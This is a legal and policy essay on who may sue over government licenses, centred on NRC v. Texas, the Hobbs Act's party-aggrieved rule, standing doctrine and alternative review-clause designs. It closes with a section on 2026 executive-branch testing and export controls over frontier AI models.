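Almost anyone who objects to a license can argue that the agency had no power to grant it, so the exception threatened to make the party-status requirement meaningless. It was also looser than *Kyne* because it did not require a challenger to identify a specific prohibition. Other appeals courts did not adopt it. In February 2023, the Tenth Circuit dismissed New Mexico's challenge to the same Texas license. New Mexico had commented on the project but had not intervened, and the court rejected its ultra vires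 claim.

The Fifth Circuit nevertheless applied its exception that August and canceled the license. When the full court declined to rehear the case in March 2024, Judge Jones and five colleagues defended the exception, while Judge Stephen Higginson wanted the full court to reconsider it.

### The test in 2025

In *NRC v. Texas*, the U.S. Supreme Court limited ultra vires review to cases that meet three conditions:

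- The agency acted entirely beyond the powers Congress gave it and violated a specific prohibition in a statute.
- No statute already gives the injured person a meaningful and adequate opportunity for judicial review.
- No statute rules out every other form of review.

Justice Kavanaugh also quoted a 2009 D.C. Circuit opinion that called such a claim "essentially a Hail Mary pass," a desperate long throw at the end of a football game.

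Texas and Fasken had no specific prohibition to rely on, whereas in *Kyne* Congress had told the Board what it "shall not" do. The closest provision in the 1982 Nuclear Waste Policy Act is the clause beginning "nothing," which does not order the NRC to refuse a license. Even Justice Gorsuch had to infer a ban from a list of permitted storage sites.

Kavanaugh therefore considered this an ordinary dispute about the NRC's authority, which Texas and Fasken had tried to "dress up" as an ultra vires claim. He wrote that even a judge who disagreed with *Bullcreek*, the D.C. Circuit's decision in the NRC's favor, would have no grounds for ultra vires review.

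The U.S. Supreme Court also rejected the claim on the separate ground that Texas and Fasken already had a route to court through intervention. A nonparty that could have petitioned to intervene would therefore still lose, even if the law prohibited the agency's action much more clearly.

This is a convincing answer to Texas, which never petitioned, but a less satisfying one to Fasken, which petitioned and lost. The Court evidently thinks a fair chance to become a party is enough, even for someone who fails to become one. The professionals in *Kyne* had no comparable chance.

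Kavanaugh also pointed out two oddities in the theory. Ultra vires claims normally start in a district court, and Fasken's lawyer admitted at oral argument that no precedent supported starting one in an appeals court. Fasken had also conceded that the Hobbs Act's 60-day deadline applied to its claim, but it could not explain why that deadline should bind a challenger when the "party aggrieved" requirement, in the same sentence of the Act, did not. No justice, including the dissenters, adopted the ultra vires argument.

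### What a stronger claim would need

A challenger might argue that the NRC misread "special nuclear material" when it relied partly on that term to claim authority over spent fuel. Congress gave the NRC power to license special nuclear material, and the dispute is about how far that power extends. An admitted party could win on this argument, but a nonparty could not bring it as an ultra vires claim.

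Suppose the NRC licensed the country's first permanent repository to hold 100,000 metric tons of spent fuel. The 1982 Act requires the NRC to cap that repository at 70,000 metric tons until a second one is operating. The license would violate a numerical limit that leaves little room for interpretation, much as the Board violated the voting requirement in *Kyne*.

Even this claim would probably fail, because opponents could have petitioned to intervene in the repository case. To succeed, a challenger would need to show that the NRC violated a clear prohibition and that there was no other way to get judicial review. A challenger might be able to show both if the NRC gave no notice of the application, refused to accept petitions and then issued the license. A court could then cancel the license, as the district court in *Kyne* set aside the Board's decision. But the hearing provision makes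 it unlikely that the NRC would shut out challengers so completely.

### Ultra vires claims since the ruling

The Fifth Circuit dismissed the Texas case in September 2025 because the challengers had another path to judicial review. It did not discuss the need for a specific prohibition or say whether any of its 1982 exception remains. Little of the exception can remain in NRC licensing cases, where outsiders can petition to intervene. It might matter more at an agency that does not let outsiders into its proceedings, but a nonparty there could often sue under the Administrative Procedure Act instead.

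Outside nuclear law, ultra vires claims have become common in lawsuits against the Trump administration, with mixed results. In *Global Health Council v. Trump*, decided in August 2025, organizations that received foreign aid grants argued that the administration could not refuse to spend money Congress had appropriated. A divided D.C. Circuit panel held that they could not recast a dispute about spending statutes as an ultra vires claim, and it overturned the part of an injunction requiring the administration to make the money available.

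Challengers have done better against the president's own orders. The Supreme Court held in 1992 that the president is not an "agency" under the Administrative Procedure Act, so people often have no statute that lets them challenge a presidential order directly. Lawfare's *NRC v. Texas and Nonstatutory Review of Executive Action*, published soon after the ruling, argues that courts apply the strict test mainly where Congress has limited review of an agency's decisions. It says courts have been more lenient toward constitutional claims and challenges to presidential orders, where they see no sign that Congress wanted to keep people out of court. Its author, whose organization publishes guides to this kind of litigation, predicted that the ruling would do little to protect the president's actions.

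The tariff litigation fits that prediction. The Administrative Procedure Act did not apply to the tariffs that President Trump had imposed under an emergency powers law, but the Court of International Trade still reviewed them and ruled against them in May 2025. The Supreme Court agreed in February 2026 that the law did not authorize the tariffs. In another example from Lawfare, a district court temporarily blocked a proclamation that barred Harvard's international students from entering the country.

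Just Security, a law and policy journal, had 176 cases with ultra vires claims in its litigation tracker at the end of July 2026. It reports that over the previous year courts had used the doctrine to declare three of the administration's actions unlawful:

- a plan to build a White House ballroom with private money
- the deployment of the National Guard to Chicago
- a $100,000 fee for H-1B visas, which employers use to hire skilled foreign workers.

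In December 2025, the Supreme Court refused to let the Chicago deployment go ahead during the litigation. Judges disagreed about the visa fee, and one in Washington upheld it that same month. The count of 176 cases measures how often people try the argument, whether or not it succeeds.

The ACLU of DC (2025), the local affiliate of the American Civil Liberties Union, asked the D.C. Circuit to make the distinction between strict and generous review explicit. It argued that courts should apply *Kyne*'s strict test only if a statute limits judicial review, and otherwise use the ordinary standard from *McAnnulty*. That case concerned the president's power to exclude parts of the government from the federal labor-relations law. The ACLU of DC (2026) repeated the argument in May in a case brought by the National Trust for Historic Preservation.

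That distinction makes sense of most of these results. But it would not help a nonparty challenge an NRC license, because the NRC is an agency and the Hobbs Act limits review of its licenses.

### Challenging the regulation behind a license

Opponents can comment on a proposed NRC regulation and then sue within 60 days of the final version, because commenting normally makes them parties to the rulemaking. They don't need to file a contention or get permission to intervene. A win can hold up new licenses, but it does not cancel those the NRC has already issued, because each license is a separate order with its own deadline for suing.

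In *New York v. NRC* (2012), four states, a Native American community and several environmental groups challenged an NRC rule on the risks of storing spent fuel until a repository opened. The D.C. Circuit canceled the rule, partly because the agency had not considered what would happen if no repository ever opened. The NRC then stopped issuing new reactor licenses and renewals that depended on the rule, though existing reactors kept their licenses. It resumed about two years later, after adopting the 2014 rule on long-term storage that still keeps the subject out of individual licensing cases.

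This route is not available for an old regulation such as the NRC's 1980 rules on private storage. The Hobbs Act's 60-day deadline starts when the agency enters its order, so someone who buys a ranch beside a storage site today is too late to challenge those rules. The deadline was different in *Corner Post v. Federal Reserve* (2024), where the Supreme Court let a truck stop that opened in 2018 challenge a 2011 regulation on debit card fees. The six-year limit in that case began only when the regulation first harmed the business. The D.C. Circuit does let people challenge an old regulation when an agency applies it to them, but in a licensing case the NRC would first have to admit them as parties.

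### Asking the agency to change its mind

The Administrative Procedure Act gives interested people the right to petition an agency to adopt, change or repeal a regulation. If the NRC refuses, the petitioner can challenge the refusal in a court of appeals under the Hobbs Act. Courts usually defer to such refusals because agencies have to set their own priorities. But in *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007), the Supreme Court overturned the Environmental Protection Agency's refusal to regulate greenhouse gases from new cars because the agency had misread its statute.

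A purely legal objection is therefore the best kind to raise in a petition, and Texas has one. It could ask the NRC to repeal the part of its 1980 regulations that covers private storage away from reactors. If the NRC refused because it believed it had the necessary power, Texas could ask the Fifth Circuit to decide whether it did. The Hobbs Act lets challengers sue where they are based, so Texas would not have to go to the D.C. Circuit, where *Bullcreek* is binding. Texas would still have to show a current injury, which is harder now that the company has stopped developing the West Texas site.

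Texas would also have difficulty persuading the Supreme Court if the case returned there. In *A Merits Non-Dodge*, published in The Regulatory Review, Nabil Shaikh, a federal appeals court clerk and former staff member of the publication, notes that six justices joined the passage supporting the NRC's authority and expects them to hold to that view. His prediction is reasonable, although those justices expressly left the question undecided.

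Even if Texas won, the court would be ruling on the regulation, so ISP's license would not end automatically. Texas would have to ask the NRC to revoke it. NRC rules let anyone make this request at any time, whether or not they took part in the original licensing proceeding. This is the most direct way to seek the end of an existing license, but the NRC, which granted the license, decides whether to revoke it.

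Courts rarely overturn a refusal to revoke a license. In *Florida Power & Light v. Lorion* (1985), a Florida resident had asked the NRC to suspend the Turkey Point reactor's license. The Supreme Court held that a challenge to the NRC's refusal belonged in an appeals court. On the same day, in *Heckler v. Chaney*, it held that courts should presume they cannot review an agency's decision not to take enforcement action. The D.C. Circuit has since applied that presumption to such refusals by the NRC. A request to revoke is therefore most useful when there is new evidence that might persuade the NRC itself.

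### Separate environmental lawsuits

Opponents sometimes try to avoid the limits on challenging a license by suing under an environmental law. In a footnote, the U.S. Supreme Court cited two appeals court decisions that had rejected such attempts. In *American Bird Conservancy v. FCC* (2008), conservation groups sued in district court over communications towers in Hawaii that they believed endangered protected seabirds. The Ninth Circuit held that their claim under the Endangered Species Act was really an objection to the towers' licenses, which only the D.C. Circuit could review. In *Center for Biological Diversity v. EPA* (2017), the D.C. Circuit likewise held that objections to a pesticide's approval had to follow the review process in the pesticide law.

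Anyone who objects that the NRC studied a storage site badly will therefore usually have to raise the objection as a party. Even parties have had less to gain from such objections since May 2025, when the Supreme Court decided *Seven County*, a case about a railroad line to oil fields. According to the Environmental Law Institute (2026), the main principle of Kavanaugh's opinion is that courts should give agencies substantial deference on environmental reviews and not add requirements of their own.

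A separate lawsuit can work if the project also needs approval from another agency. In 2006 the NRC licensed Private Fuel Storage, a group of utilities, to store spent fuel on the Skull Valley Band of Goshute's reservation in Utah, the off-site project that Gorsuch noted was never built. Later that year the Interior Department rejected the lease and refused permission to use federal land to bring in the fuel. The company and the tribe challenged both decisions in a district court and won in 2010, but by then the project had been delayed for years, and the company gave it up in 2012.

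Opponents could have brought the same kind of lawsuit if the Interior Department had given its approval. The Administrative Procedure Act generally allows any person aggrieved by such a decision to challenge it, even someone who took no part in the NRC's proceeding. A successful challenge would leave the NRC license in force, but the company might be unable to use it.

### Disputing the agency's reading in another case

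Two days after *NRC v. Texas*, the Supreme Court made it easier to dispute an agency's interpretation of a law outside Hobbs Act review. In *McLaughlin Chiropractic Associates v. McKesson* (2025), a chiropractic practice had sued a healthcare company for sending it unsolicited advertisements by fax. During the lawsuit, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) issued an order saying that the law on junk faxes did not cover those received through an online service. The lower courts thought the Hobbs Act required them to follow the order, since nobody had challenged it within 60 days.

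The Supreme Court disagreed, 6–3, in another opinion by Kavanaugh. The Court held that the Hobbs Act controls who may ask a court to review an agency's order before anyone enforces the law in question. But when someone later sues to enforce the law, the district court must decide for itself what the law means, giving the agency's view appropriate respect. Justice Kagan, joined by Justices Sotomayor and Jackson, argued in dissent that Congress had given the appeals courts exclusive power to decide whether such orders are valid, including in enforcement cases.

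The two rulings are compatible because the chiropractors sued for damages under the statute. The FCC's order was an obstacle to that claim, but they did not ask the court to cancel it. A neighbor who asks a district court to cancel an NRC license is still bringing the kind of challenge that the Hobbs Act reserves for parties in the appeals courts.

*McLaughlin* could matter if a dispute over nuclear storage reached court in some other form. If the NRC penalized a company for storing spent fuel without a license, the company could argue that the Atomic Energy Act does not cover spent fuel. Texas might also benefit if a storage company sued to overturn the state's ban, arguing that federal law overrides it. The state could reply that the NRC had no power to license the site.

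A court might not consider that defense. *McLaughlin* involved an agency's general interpretation of a statute, while a license is a decision about one company, so a judge might see Texas's argument as a collateral attack on the license. Texas could also lose on the merits, as Utah did in 2004 when the Tenth Circuit struck down state laws meant to stop the Skull Valley project. If Texas won, the license would formally remain valid, but the state could enforce its ban.

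## Choosing who may sue over a license

A legislature that creates a license decides who may contest it largely through the review clause, the part of the statute that says who may challenge the agency's decision in court, where and by when. A few words in that clause can change the result. On June 18, 2025, the U.S. Supreme Court held that Texas could not challenge the license for a nuclear site in the state, because Congress had written "party aggrieved." Two days later, in *Food and Drug Administration v. R. J. Reynolds Vapor Co.* (2025), the Court let a vape shop and an association of gas stations and convenience stores challenge a refusal issued to a manufacturer, because Congress had written "any person adversely affected." Chief Justice Roberts and Justices Kagan, Kavanaugh and Barrett were in the majority both times.

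### The wording of the main clauses

The Hobbs Act allows only a "party aggrieved" to sue, so anyone other than the applicant must first be admitted to the licensing proceeding under the agency's rules. In *Envirocare of Utah v. NRC* (1999), a radioactive waste disposal company objected that the NRC was licensing its rivals on easier terms. The NRC refused it a hearing because its interest was purely commercial. The D.C. Circuit upheld the refusal, reasoning that an agency need not use the courts' standing test and may admit fewer people than a court would.

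Competitors can sue more easily under broader wording. In *FCC v. Sanders Brothers* (1940), a radio station appealed a license that the Federal Communications Commission had granted to a newspaper in Dubuque, Iowa. The Supreme Court held that the agency had no duty to protect the station from competition. But the station could still appeal, because it stood to lose money and Congress had allowed appeals by anyone "aggrieved or whose interests are adversely affected." The Court added that a financially injured rival might be the only one with enough at stake to challenge the agency's legal errors in court.

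"Person aggrieved" is shorthand for the Administrative Procedure Act's test, which also covers people whom an agency's action has "adversely affected." Courts ask whether the challenger's interest is arguably one that the licensing statute protects or regulates, and most people with a real injury pass. This test also usually applies if the legislature writes no review clause. According to the Congressional Research Service's *An Introduction to Judicial Review of Federal Agency Action*, the Act covers only final agency action that no other statute shields from review.

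The 2009 tobacco law allows a suit by "any person adversely affected" by the FDA's refusal to approve a product, and *R.J. Reynolds* shows how far that phrase extends. The FDA had refused to approve the company's Vuse Alto e-cigarettes, finding that the company had not shown that selling them would be "appropriate for the protection of the public health." The FDA argued that only the applicant could be adversely affected by such a refusal.

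Justice Barrett, writing for seven justices, replied that Congress would have written "applicant" if it had meant that. Congress had used narrower words elsewhere in the same law, allowing only the "holder of [the] application" to challenge the withdrawal of an approval. Courts had long read "adversely affected" broadly under the Administrative Procedure Act, and she presumed it meant the same in other statutes. One brief counted 124 statutes with some version of the phrase. The retailers qualified because the refusal meant they would either lose sales or risk criminal penalties by selling the products anyway.

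Justice Jackson, joined by Justice Sotomayor, objected that the approval process involves only the manufacturer and the FDA, and she doubted that Congress meant to protect retailers, who have no role in it. The majority's reading also has the odd result that retailers can challenge the FDA's refusal to approve a product they normally have never sold, but not its withdrawal of approval for a product their business depends on. Barrett answered that Congress had made that choice. Barrett's textual argument was stronger, and drafters should expect a court to assume that any difference in wording between two review clauses in one statute is deliberate.

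The list of reviewable decisions matters as much as the list of challengers. The tobacco clause covers refusals but not approvals, so a parents' group that opposed an approved e-cigarette would have to sue under another law.

The choice of court matters too. R.J. Reynolds alone could have sued in Washington or in its home circuit, the Fourth. By joining with retailers from Texas and Mississippi, it was able to sue in the Fifth Circuit, the only appeals court to have sided with e-cigarette makers over FDA refusals, according to Bloomberg Law's *Justices Side With E-Cigarette Makers in FDA Venue Dispute*. The justices left open whether every challenger in a joint case must be entitled to sue in the chosen court. A legislature can prevent challengers from choosing their court by naming a single one, as Congress did for radio licenses, where appeals go to the D.C. Circuit.

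Citizen-suit clauses have the broadest wording on who may sue, but they mostly target people who break the law and agencies that skip a mandatory duty. Under the Endangered Species Act, "any person may commence a civil suit on his own behalf." In *Bennett v. Spear* (1997), the Supreme Court read those words to cover everyone the Constitution allows into court, including Oregon ranchers who wanted less protection for fish. It also held that complaints about how the government administers the Act belonged under the Administrative Procedure Act. A neighbor could use a citizen suit against a plant that violates its license, but seldom against the decision to grant one.

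Other clauses bar review, such as the parts of the Medicare law that provide that there "shall be no administrative or judicial review" of certain payment decisions. Congress has also exempted export licensing from the Administrative Procedure Act's review provisions. Courts can usually still hear constitutional claims. In *Webster v. Doe* (1988), a dismissed CIA employee could not contest his dismissal under the agency's statute but could argue that the agency had violated his constitutional rights.

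A statute can also bar lawsuits by implication. In *Block v. Community Nutrition Institute* (1984), milk consumers challenged federal orders regulating milk prices. The statute allowed milk handlers to sue after first complaining to the Department of Agriculture, but it did not mention consumers. The Court held that consumers could not sue at all, because their lawsuits would have let people bypass that procedure.

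The table compares how the clauses apply when an agency grants a license or, for the applicant, refuses one. The entries are for a challenger who has the kind of injury the Constitution requires and no route to court other than the clause.

| Wording | Applicant | Competitor | Host state | Neighbor | Advocacy group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Holder of the application" | Yes | No | No | No | No |
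| "Party aggrieved," with NRC-style admission | Yes | Rarely, since a purely commercial interest is not enough | If admitted | If admitted | If admitted |
| "Person aggrieved" | Yes | Usually | Yes, for harm to its own land or finances | Yes | Usually through an injured member |
| "Any person adversely affected" | Yes | Usually | Yes, for harm to its own land or finances | Yes | Usually through an injured member |
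| Citizen suit | Rarely | To enforce the license or a mandatory duty | To enforce the license or a mandatory duty | To enforce the license or a mandatory duty | To enforce the license or a mandatory duty |
| Bar on review | Constitutional claims only | Constitutional claims only | Constitutional claims only | Constitutional claims only | Constitutional claims only |

### The constitutional minimum

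Congress can narrow the group of people who may sue, but it cannot let someone sue in federal court without the standing the Constitution requires. To have standing, a person must have suffered a concrete injury, or be likely to suffer one soon, that probably results from the challenged action and that a court order would probably remedy.

Doctors and medical associations opposed to abortion fell short of this minimum in the Supreme Court case *Food and Drug Administration v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine* (2024). They sued over FDA decisions that made the abortion drug mifepristone easier to obtain. In 2016 the agency had extended the drug's approved use from seven weeks of pregnancy to ten, let nurse practitioners prescribe it and cut the required visits from three to one. In 2021 it stopped enforcing the last required visit. None of the plaintiffs prescribed or used the drug, and the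 Court unanimously held that they lacked standing.

The doctors argued that they might have to treat complications against their consciences. The Supreme Court accepted that this would be a real injury, but federal law lets doctors refuse, and the plaintiffs could not name anyone whom a hospital had forced to take part. The doctors also feared losing time to extra patients and paying more for insurance, which the Court found too speculative. The associations pointed to the money they had spent on studies and petitions, but Justice Kavanaugh wrote that an organization "cannot spend its way into standing."

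He also listed injuries that courts readily accept when the government regulates someone else, including a competitor's lost business and a drop in the value of adjacent property. Competitors and neighbors therefore have an advantage in challenging a license. In *Lujan v. Defenders of Wildlife* (1992), the Court gave the example of a person living next to the site of a federally licensed dam, who may sue over a missing environmental impact statement without proving that the statement would have stopped the dam.

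*Lujan* also shows that plaintiffs need an injury even when a statute broadly allows suits. The plaintiffs sued under the Endangered Species Act's citizen-suit clause over American-funded projects abroad. Two of their members had visited the affected habitats in Egypt and Sri Lanka and hoped to return "some day." Without definite plans, they had no imminent injury, and Congress could not give them a right to sue based only on their interest in having the government obey the law.

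In *Alliance*, the Supreme Court considered the suggestion that if these doctors could not sue, perhaps nobody could, and answered that some disputes belong to the political process. A drafter therefore cannot assume that every unlawful license will have a challenger with standing, especially where a danger is spread thinly over the whole population. The constitutional test for standing binds only federal courts, so the legislature can still give people who fail it a voice before the agency, and a state could let any resident contest a state license in its own courts.

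### The case for requiring intervention

Supporters of the nuclear rule can argue that it produces a tested record. An intervenor can bring experts and challenge the applicant's evidence before judges with technical training. An appeals court then reviews a record that both sides have developed and does not have to sort out the engineering itself.

That argument depends on the agency admitting someone and holding a real hearing. NRC hearings have become less like trials. In its March 2026 proposal, the NRC described a long shift toward simpler procedures and written evidence, and said that only uranium enrichment plants still require formal hearings. In the ISP case, the board heard no evidence. The Fifth Circuit had the staff's safety report and an environmental statement with responses to public comments. Both documents would have existed without any intervention rule.

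Intervention can also reveal problems before construction begins, when they are cheaper to fix. The Sierra Club's contention about lizard habitats led ISP to supply the missing information. But a detailed public comment could have done the same, and people can comment on a draft statement after seeing the agency's analysis. A contention is more likely to force the applicant to answer, because the board can rule against an applicant who ignores it.

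The licensee's need for finality is a stronger argument. The D.C. Circuit resolved the refused petitioners' challenges in the ISP case in January 2023, 16 months after the NRC issued the license. The nonparties' lawsuit in the Fifth Circuit kept the license in doubt for another two years and eight months, until September 2025. In Bloomberg Law's *Supreme Court Hints Nuclear Regulatory Body Can Issue Licenses* (2025), Jennifer Fischell and two colleagues at the law firm MoloLamken noted that off-site storage takes years of planning and millions of dollars. They thought the Supreme Court's opinion could encourage investment, though mainly because the majority had signaled support for the NRC's authority.

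The best reply to the concern about finality is that it comes mostly from the filing deadline. Challengers under the Administrative Procedure Act generally have six years to sue, which can leave a license in doubt for a long time. The tobacco law lets any person adversely affected sue but gives them only 30 days. After that, a company that has not been sued knows its license is safe from such suits, however many people could have brought one.

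Environmental litigation, where injured people can usually sue without having joined an agency hearing, provides some evidence of the delay that open access can cause. *Understanding NEPA Litigation* (2024), from the Breakthrough Institute, a research group that favors faster permitting, examined 387 appeals court decisions from 2013 to 2022. On average, 4.2 years passed between the environmental review and the end of the appeal, and the agencies won about 80 percent of the cases.

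The study covers only disputes that reached an appeals court, so it cannot show how long a typical project waits. It also has no comparison group of similar projects under an intervention requirement. The long appeals in the Holtec case suggest that such a requirement does not guarantee speed, although part of the delay occurred because the NRC asked the court to wait.

The last argument is that challengers should **raise their objections with the agency first**, so that the agency can correct its mistakes and courts know what it thinks. The U.S. Supreme Court pointed out that Texas and Fasken disputed the NRC's authority in court without having done so before the agency.

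A statute can prevent this without limiting who may sue. Under the Federal Power Act, which governs hydropower licenses, a court may not consider an objection unless the challenger included it in a request for rehearing or had a reasonable ground for leaving it out. The Act also allows only parties to seek review, but a drafter could adopt either rule without the other. Early objection is least useful on purely legal questions that the agency has already settled. The NRC had claimed the disputed authority in its regulations since 1980, so an objection from Texas was unlikely to change its position.

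### The case against it

The most serious objection is that the agency controls who is admitted to the proceeding and therefore influences who can challenge it. In The Regulatory Review, Nabil Shaikh agreed with the majority on party status and the NRC's authority, but found Justice Gorsuch most persuasive when he criticized the NRC's demanding admission standards.

The NRC can answer that its licensing boards are independent and that Congress provided for them. Courts can overturn a refusal to let someone join a proceeding. These are real safeguards, but the commissioners write the rules that the boards apply and hear the first appeal, and a court that considers a refusal may never review the license itself.

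Early deadlines make the problem worse, because petitions can be due long before the agency publishes its analysis, as they were in the ISP case. Defenders of these deadlines reply that every proceeding needs a closing date, and that petitioners may file late if they learn something new. That is a good answer where the agency applies the exception generously, but it doesn't help people who discover a weakness in documents that were public all along, perhaps because the staff's analysis first explained why those documents mattered.

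Intervention is also expensive. A neighbor may have to hire an expert before the agency has published its findings, and then pay a lawyer through several rounds of filings. Under an open clause, she could wait for the decision and pay only for the court case. But she might save less than she expects, because courts tend to defer to agencies on technical questions, and a challenger who put no expert evidence into the record will often lose.

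The applicant and the agency pay for hearings too. The NRC has acknowledged that its contested cases historically ran well past the president's new time limits. Its forecast savings from the 2026 hearing rule come to about $900,000 per proceeding in which it expects a hearing request, so the full cost of a contested case must be higher. A legislature that requires intervention to spare licensees from lawsuits should also count these costs.

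The last possibility is that **nobody intervenes**. Only the applicant could then challenge the license, and it has no reason to. Kenneth Culp Davis observed in *Standing to Challenge Governmental Action* (1955) that when a court turns away the person with the best claim to sue, it in effect makes the decision unreviewable. An intervention deadline can have the same effect before anyone knows whether the license will be lawful. A rancher may reasonably leave the dispute to the state or a national group and later find that it never filed or has dropped its case.

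Defenders of limiting suits to parties can reply that everyone had notice and a chance to join the proceeding. For new reactors, the NRC's mandatory hearing partly substitutes for a challenge by an outside party. But the applicant and the agency's staff usually agree by the time of the decision, so neither is likely to appeal the license.

On balance, requiring people to object early is much easier to justify than requiring them to get the agency's permission to join the proceeding. Early objections give the agency a chance to fix its mistakes, and a short deadline gives the licensee most of the certainty it needs. Requiring permission adds some protection against weak lawsuits but creates the conflict of interest that Gorsuch described. Courts can dismiss weak cases themselves, but an outsider can do little about an unlawful license if the agency refused to let her join and a court found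 the refusal reasonable.

### Designs in between

Congress has already tried a version that relies on comments instead of admission. Under a 2015 law on large infrastructure projects, which applies to many federal permits, only someone who commented on a covered project's environmental review may challenge it in court. Some commenter must also have described the problem in enough detail to alert the agency, unless the agency gave no reasonable opportunity to do so. This is close to the result that Texas and Fasken wanted from the Hobbs Act.

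A general review clause for licenses could build on the same idea:

> Any person adversely affected by the grant or denial of a license may, within 60 days, petition the D.C. Circuit for review. The court shall consider only objections that someone raised with the agency in time for it to respond, unless there was no reasonable opportunity to raise them.

Under this wording, Texas and Fasken could have gone to court over the risks they described in their comments. They could also have argued that the NRC lacked authority, but only if another opponent had raised that point in time. The main danger is that opponents would send the agency very long comments to preserve every conceivable argument. Requiring reasonable detail helps, but the agency would still have to read the comments.

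The Communications Act allows someone who was not a party to the proceeding to appeal a radio license if they first ask the Federal Communications Commission to reconsider, normally within 30 days. The agency hears the objection before a court does, and the licensee waits only a little longer to learn whether anyone will sue.

**Automatic party status** is another option, particularly for states. At the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which licenses hydropower dams and approves interstate gas pipelines, state utility commissions and several other kinds of state agency become parties by filing a timely notice. Others file a motion and become parties if nobody opposes it within 15 days. They must explain their interest but do not need to submit anything like an NRC contention.

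Automatic status would have made Texas's mistake at the NRC easier to avoid, but it would not have excused the state's inaction, because a state would still have to file something to benefit. The disadvantage is that a state could use its status to delay a project it opposes for political reasons, although it would still need a sound legal argument to win.

The NRC partly relaxes its requirements for the host state of a permanent waste repository. The state does not have to prove an affected interest, but it must still submit at least one admissible contention. Nevada submitted 229 contentions against Yucca Mountain in 2008, and licensing boards admitted most of them the next year. This shows that a state with money and years to prepare can meet the nuclear standard, but it is little evidence that a rancher with 60 days could.

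A **public advocate** could contest a license when nobody else does. Florida's legislature created an Office of Public Counsel in 1974 to represent utility customers before the state's Public Service Commission, and the office can appeal the commission's orders. Such an office keeps its experts from one case to the next. But it has to choose between members of the public who disagree, such as neighbors who fear a plant and customers who want cheaper power. A hostile legislature can also cut its budget.

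A federal advocate's office would need an explicit right to sue. In *R.J. Reynolds*, the Supreme Court repeated an observation from 1995 that no appeals court had treated an agency acting as a regulator or policymaker as "adversely affected" or "aggrieved." Without an explicit right, the office might be able to argue before the licensing agency but not appeal its decision. A drafter should therefore name the office in the review clause, and should still expect a dispute over whether one part of the executive branch may sue another.

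**Funding for intervenors** directly lowers the cost of taking part. California's Public Utilities Commission can order a utility to pay the reasonable costs of customers and groups who contributed substantially to a decision and could not otherwise afford to take part. The utility recovers the money through its rates. Because payment comes afterward, the program rewards useful work but does not help someone who cannot pay an expert at the start. Canada's nuclear regulator has funded participation in its reviews by members of the public and Indigenous groups since 2011.

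The NRC has no program to pay intervenors, and in 1992 Congress prohibited it from using its appropriations to do so. Congress gave Nevada money to study the effects of Yucca Mountain but barred the state from spending it on litigation. The usual objection to funding is that taxpayers or customers pay for delay. California's requirement that intervenors make a substantial contribution is a reasonable safeguard, and a drafter could combine it with a small advance for expert help.

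A legislature can also **delay the license while objections are under review**. When the Environmental Protection Agency issues an air pollution permit for a large new industrial plant, anyone who commented on the draft can appeal to the agency's Environmental Appeals Board. The permit does not take effect until the appeal is over. Objectors can therefore delay construction without proving irreparable harm, which they would have to prove to get a stay from a court.

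The drawback is that even a weak appeal delays the project. FERC adopted a similar rule in 2020, which kept pipeline companies from starting construction while certain requests for rehearing were pending. It waived the rule in June 2025 to get pipelines built faster.

A narrower version could protect people whom the agency refused to admit. The license would take effect once a court had ruled on the refusal or a fixed period, such as 120 days, had passed, whichever came first. Most licenses would not be delayed, because petitioners usually learn of a refusal long before the agency finishes its review. The statute would also have to let petitioners appeal the refusal immediately and require the court to hear the appeal without waiting for the license. The D.C. Circuit waited for the license in the Holtec case.

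## How frontier AI models were being licensed in 2026

Congress has not created a frontier AI license, which would be government permission to train, release or export one of the most capable AI models. But in the summer of 2026 the executive branch gained considerable influence over which of these models American companies released, when and to whom. It used a voluntary testing program and export control law, and neither gives outsiders a proceeding to join.

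### From the June order to the August framework

President Trump ordered the testing program on June 2, 2026, in Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). He gave a group of agencies 60 days to design a framework for developers to volunteer their models for testing. The government would have access to a model for up to 30 days before the developer released it to other "trusted partners," whom the developer and the government would choose together. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses a classified benchmark to decide which models have enough cyber capability to count as "covered frontier models." The order states that nothing in the section on testing authorizes "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement."

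The disclaimer addressed some critics' fear that a voluntary review would turn into licensing. Tillipman (2026) reports in *‘Voluntary’ Until the Government Is Your Customer* that an earlier draft allowed 90 days of access and that the White House canceled a signing ceremony after technology leaders objected.

On June 12, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent a letter to Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. The letter required an export license before any foreign national, anywhere in the world, could use the new models Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had ninety minutes to comply. It could not separate foreign users from Americans that quickly, so it turned both models off for everyone.

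Lutnick wrote that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown, traces Lutnick's letter to reports that researchers had found a way around the models' safeguards, and explains that this gave access to abilities such as finding unknown software flaws and writing code to exploit them. Anthropic considered the weakness minor and common to other companies' models. An unnamed official quoted in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* blamed the company's response to the problem.

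Commerce let selected partners use Mythos 5 again on June 26. By that day, OpenAI had limited its new model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of American companies at the government's request. Lutnick withdrew the June 12 controls on June 30 and announced that Mythos 5 and Fable 5 no longer needed licenses, Fox Business reported in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Anthropic had restored worldwide access to Fable 5 by July 1, according to Bove's *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026).

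The agencies finished the voluntary framework around August 1 but did not publish it. Protect Democracy sued to obtain the text, and its *Complaint* (2026) quotes a White House official who acknowledged that the framework was unclassified but added, "that doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone."

### Whether this is licensing

The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) describes the order as a way to advance American innovation, strengthen cybersecurity and protect critical infrastructure. According to the administration, developers choose whether to take part.

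In the Lawfare article *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) calls the arrangement a "de facto AI model licensing system." The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning policy group, argues that the June export controls made the framework "voluntary" in name only. A developer deciding whether to cooperate now knows that Commerce may be able to take a model off the market within hours. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the policy group FAI, had already called the executive order an involuntary preapproval system in practice and treated the Anthropic and OpenAI episodes as confirmation.

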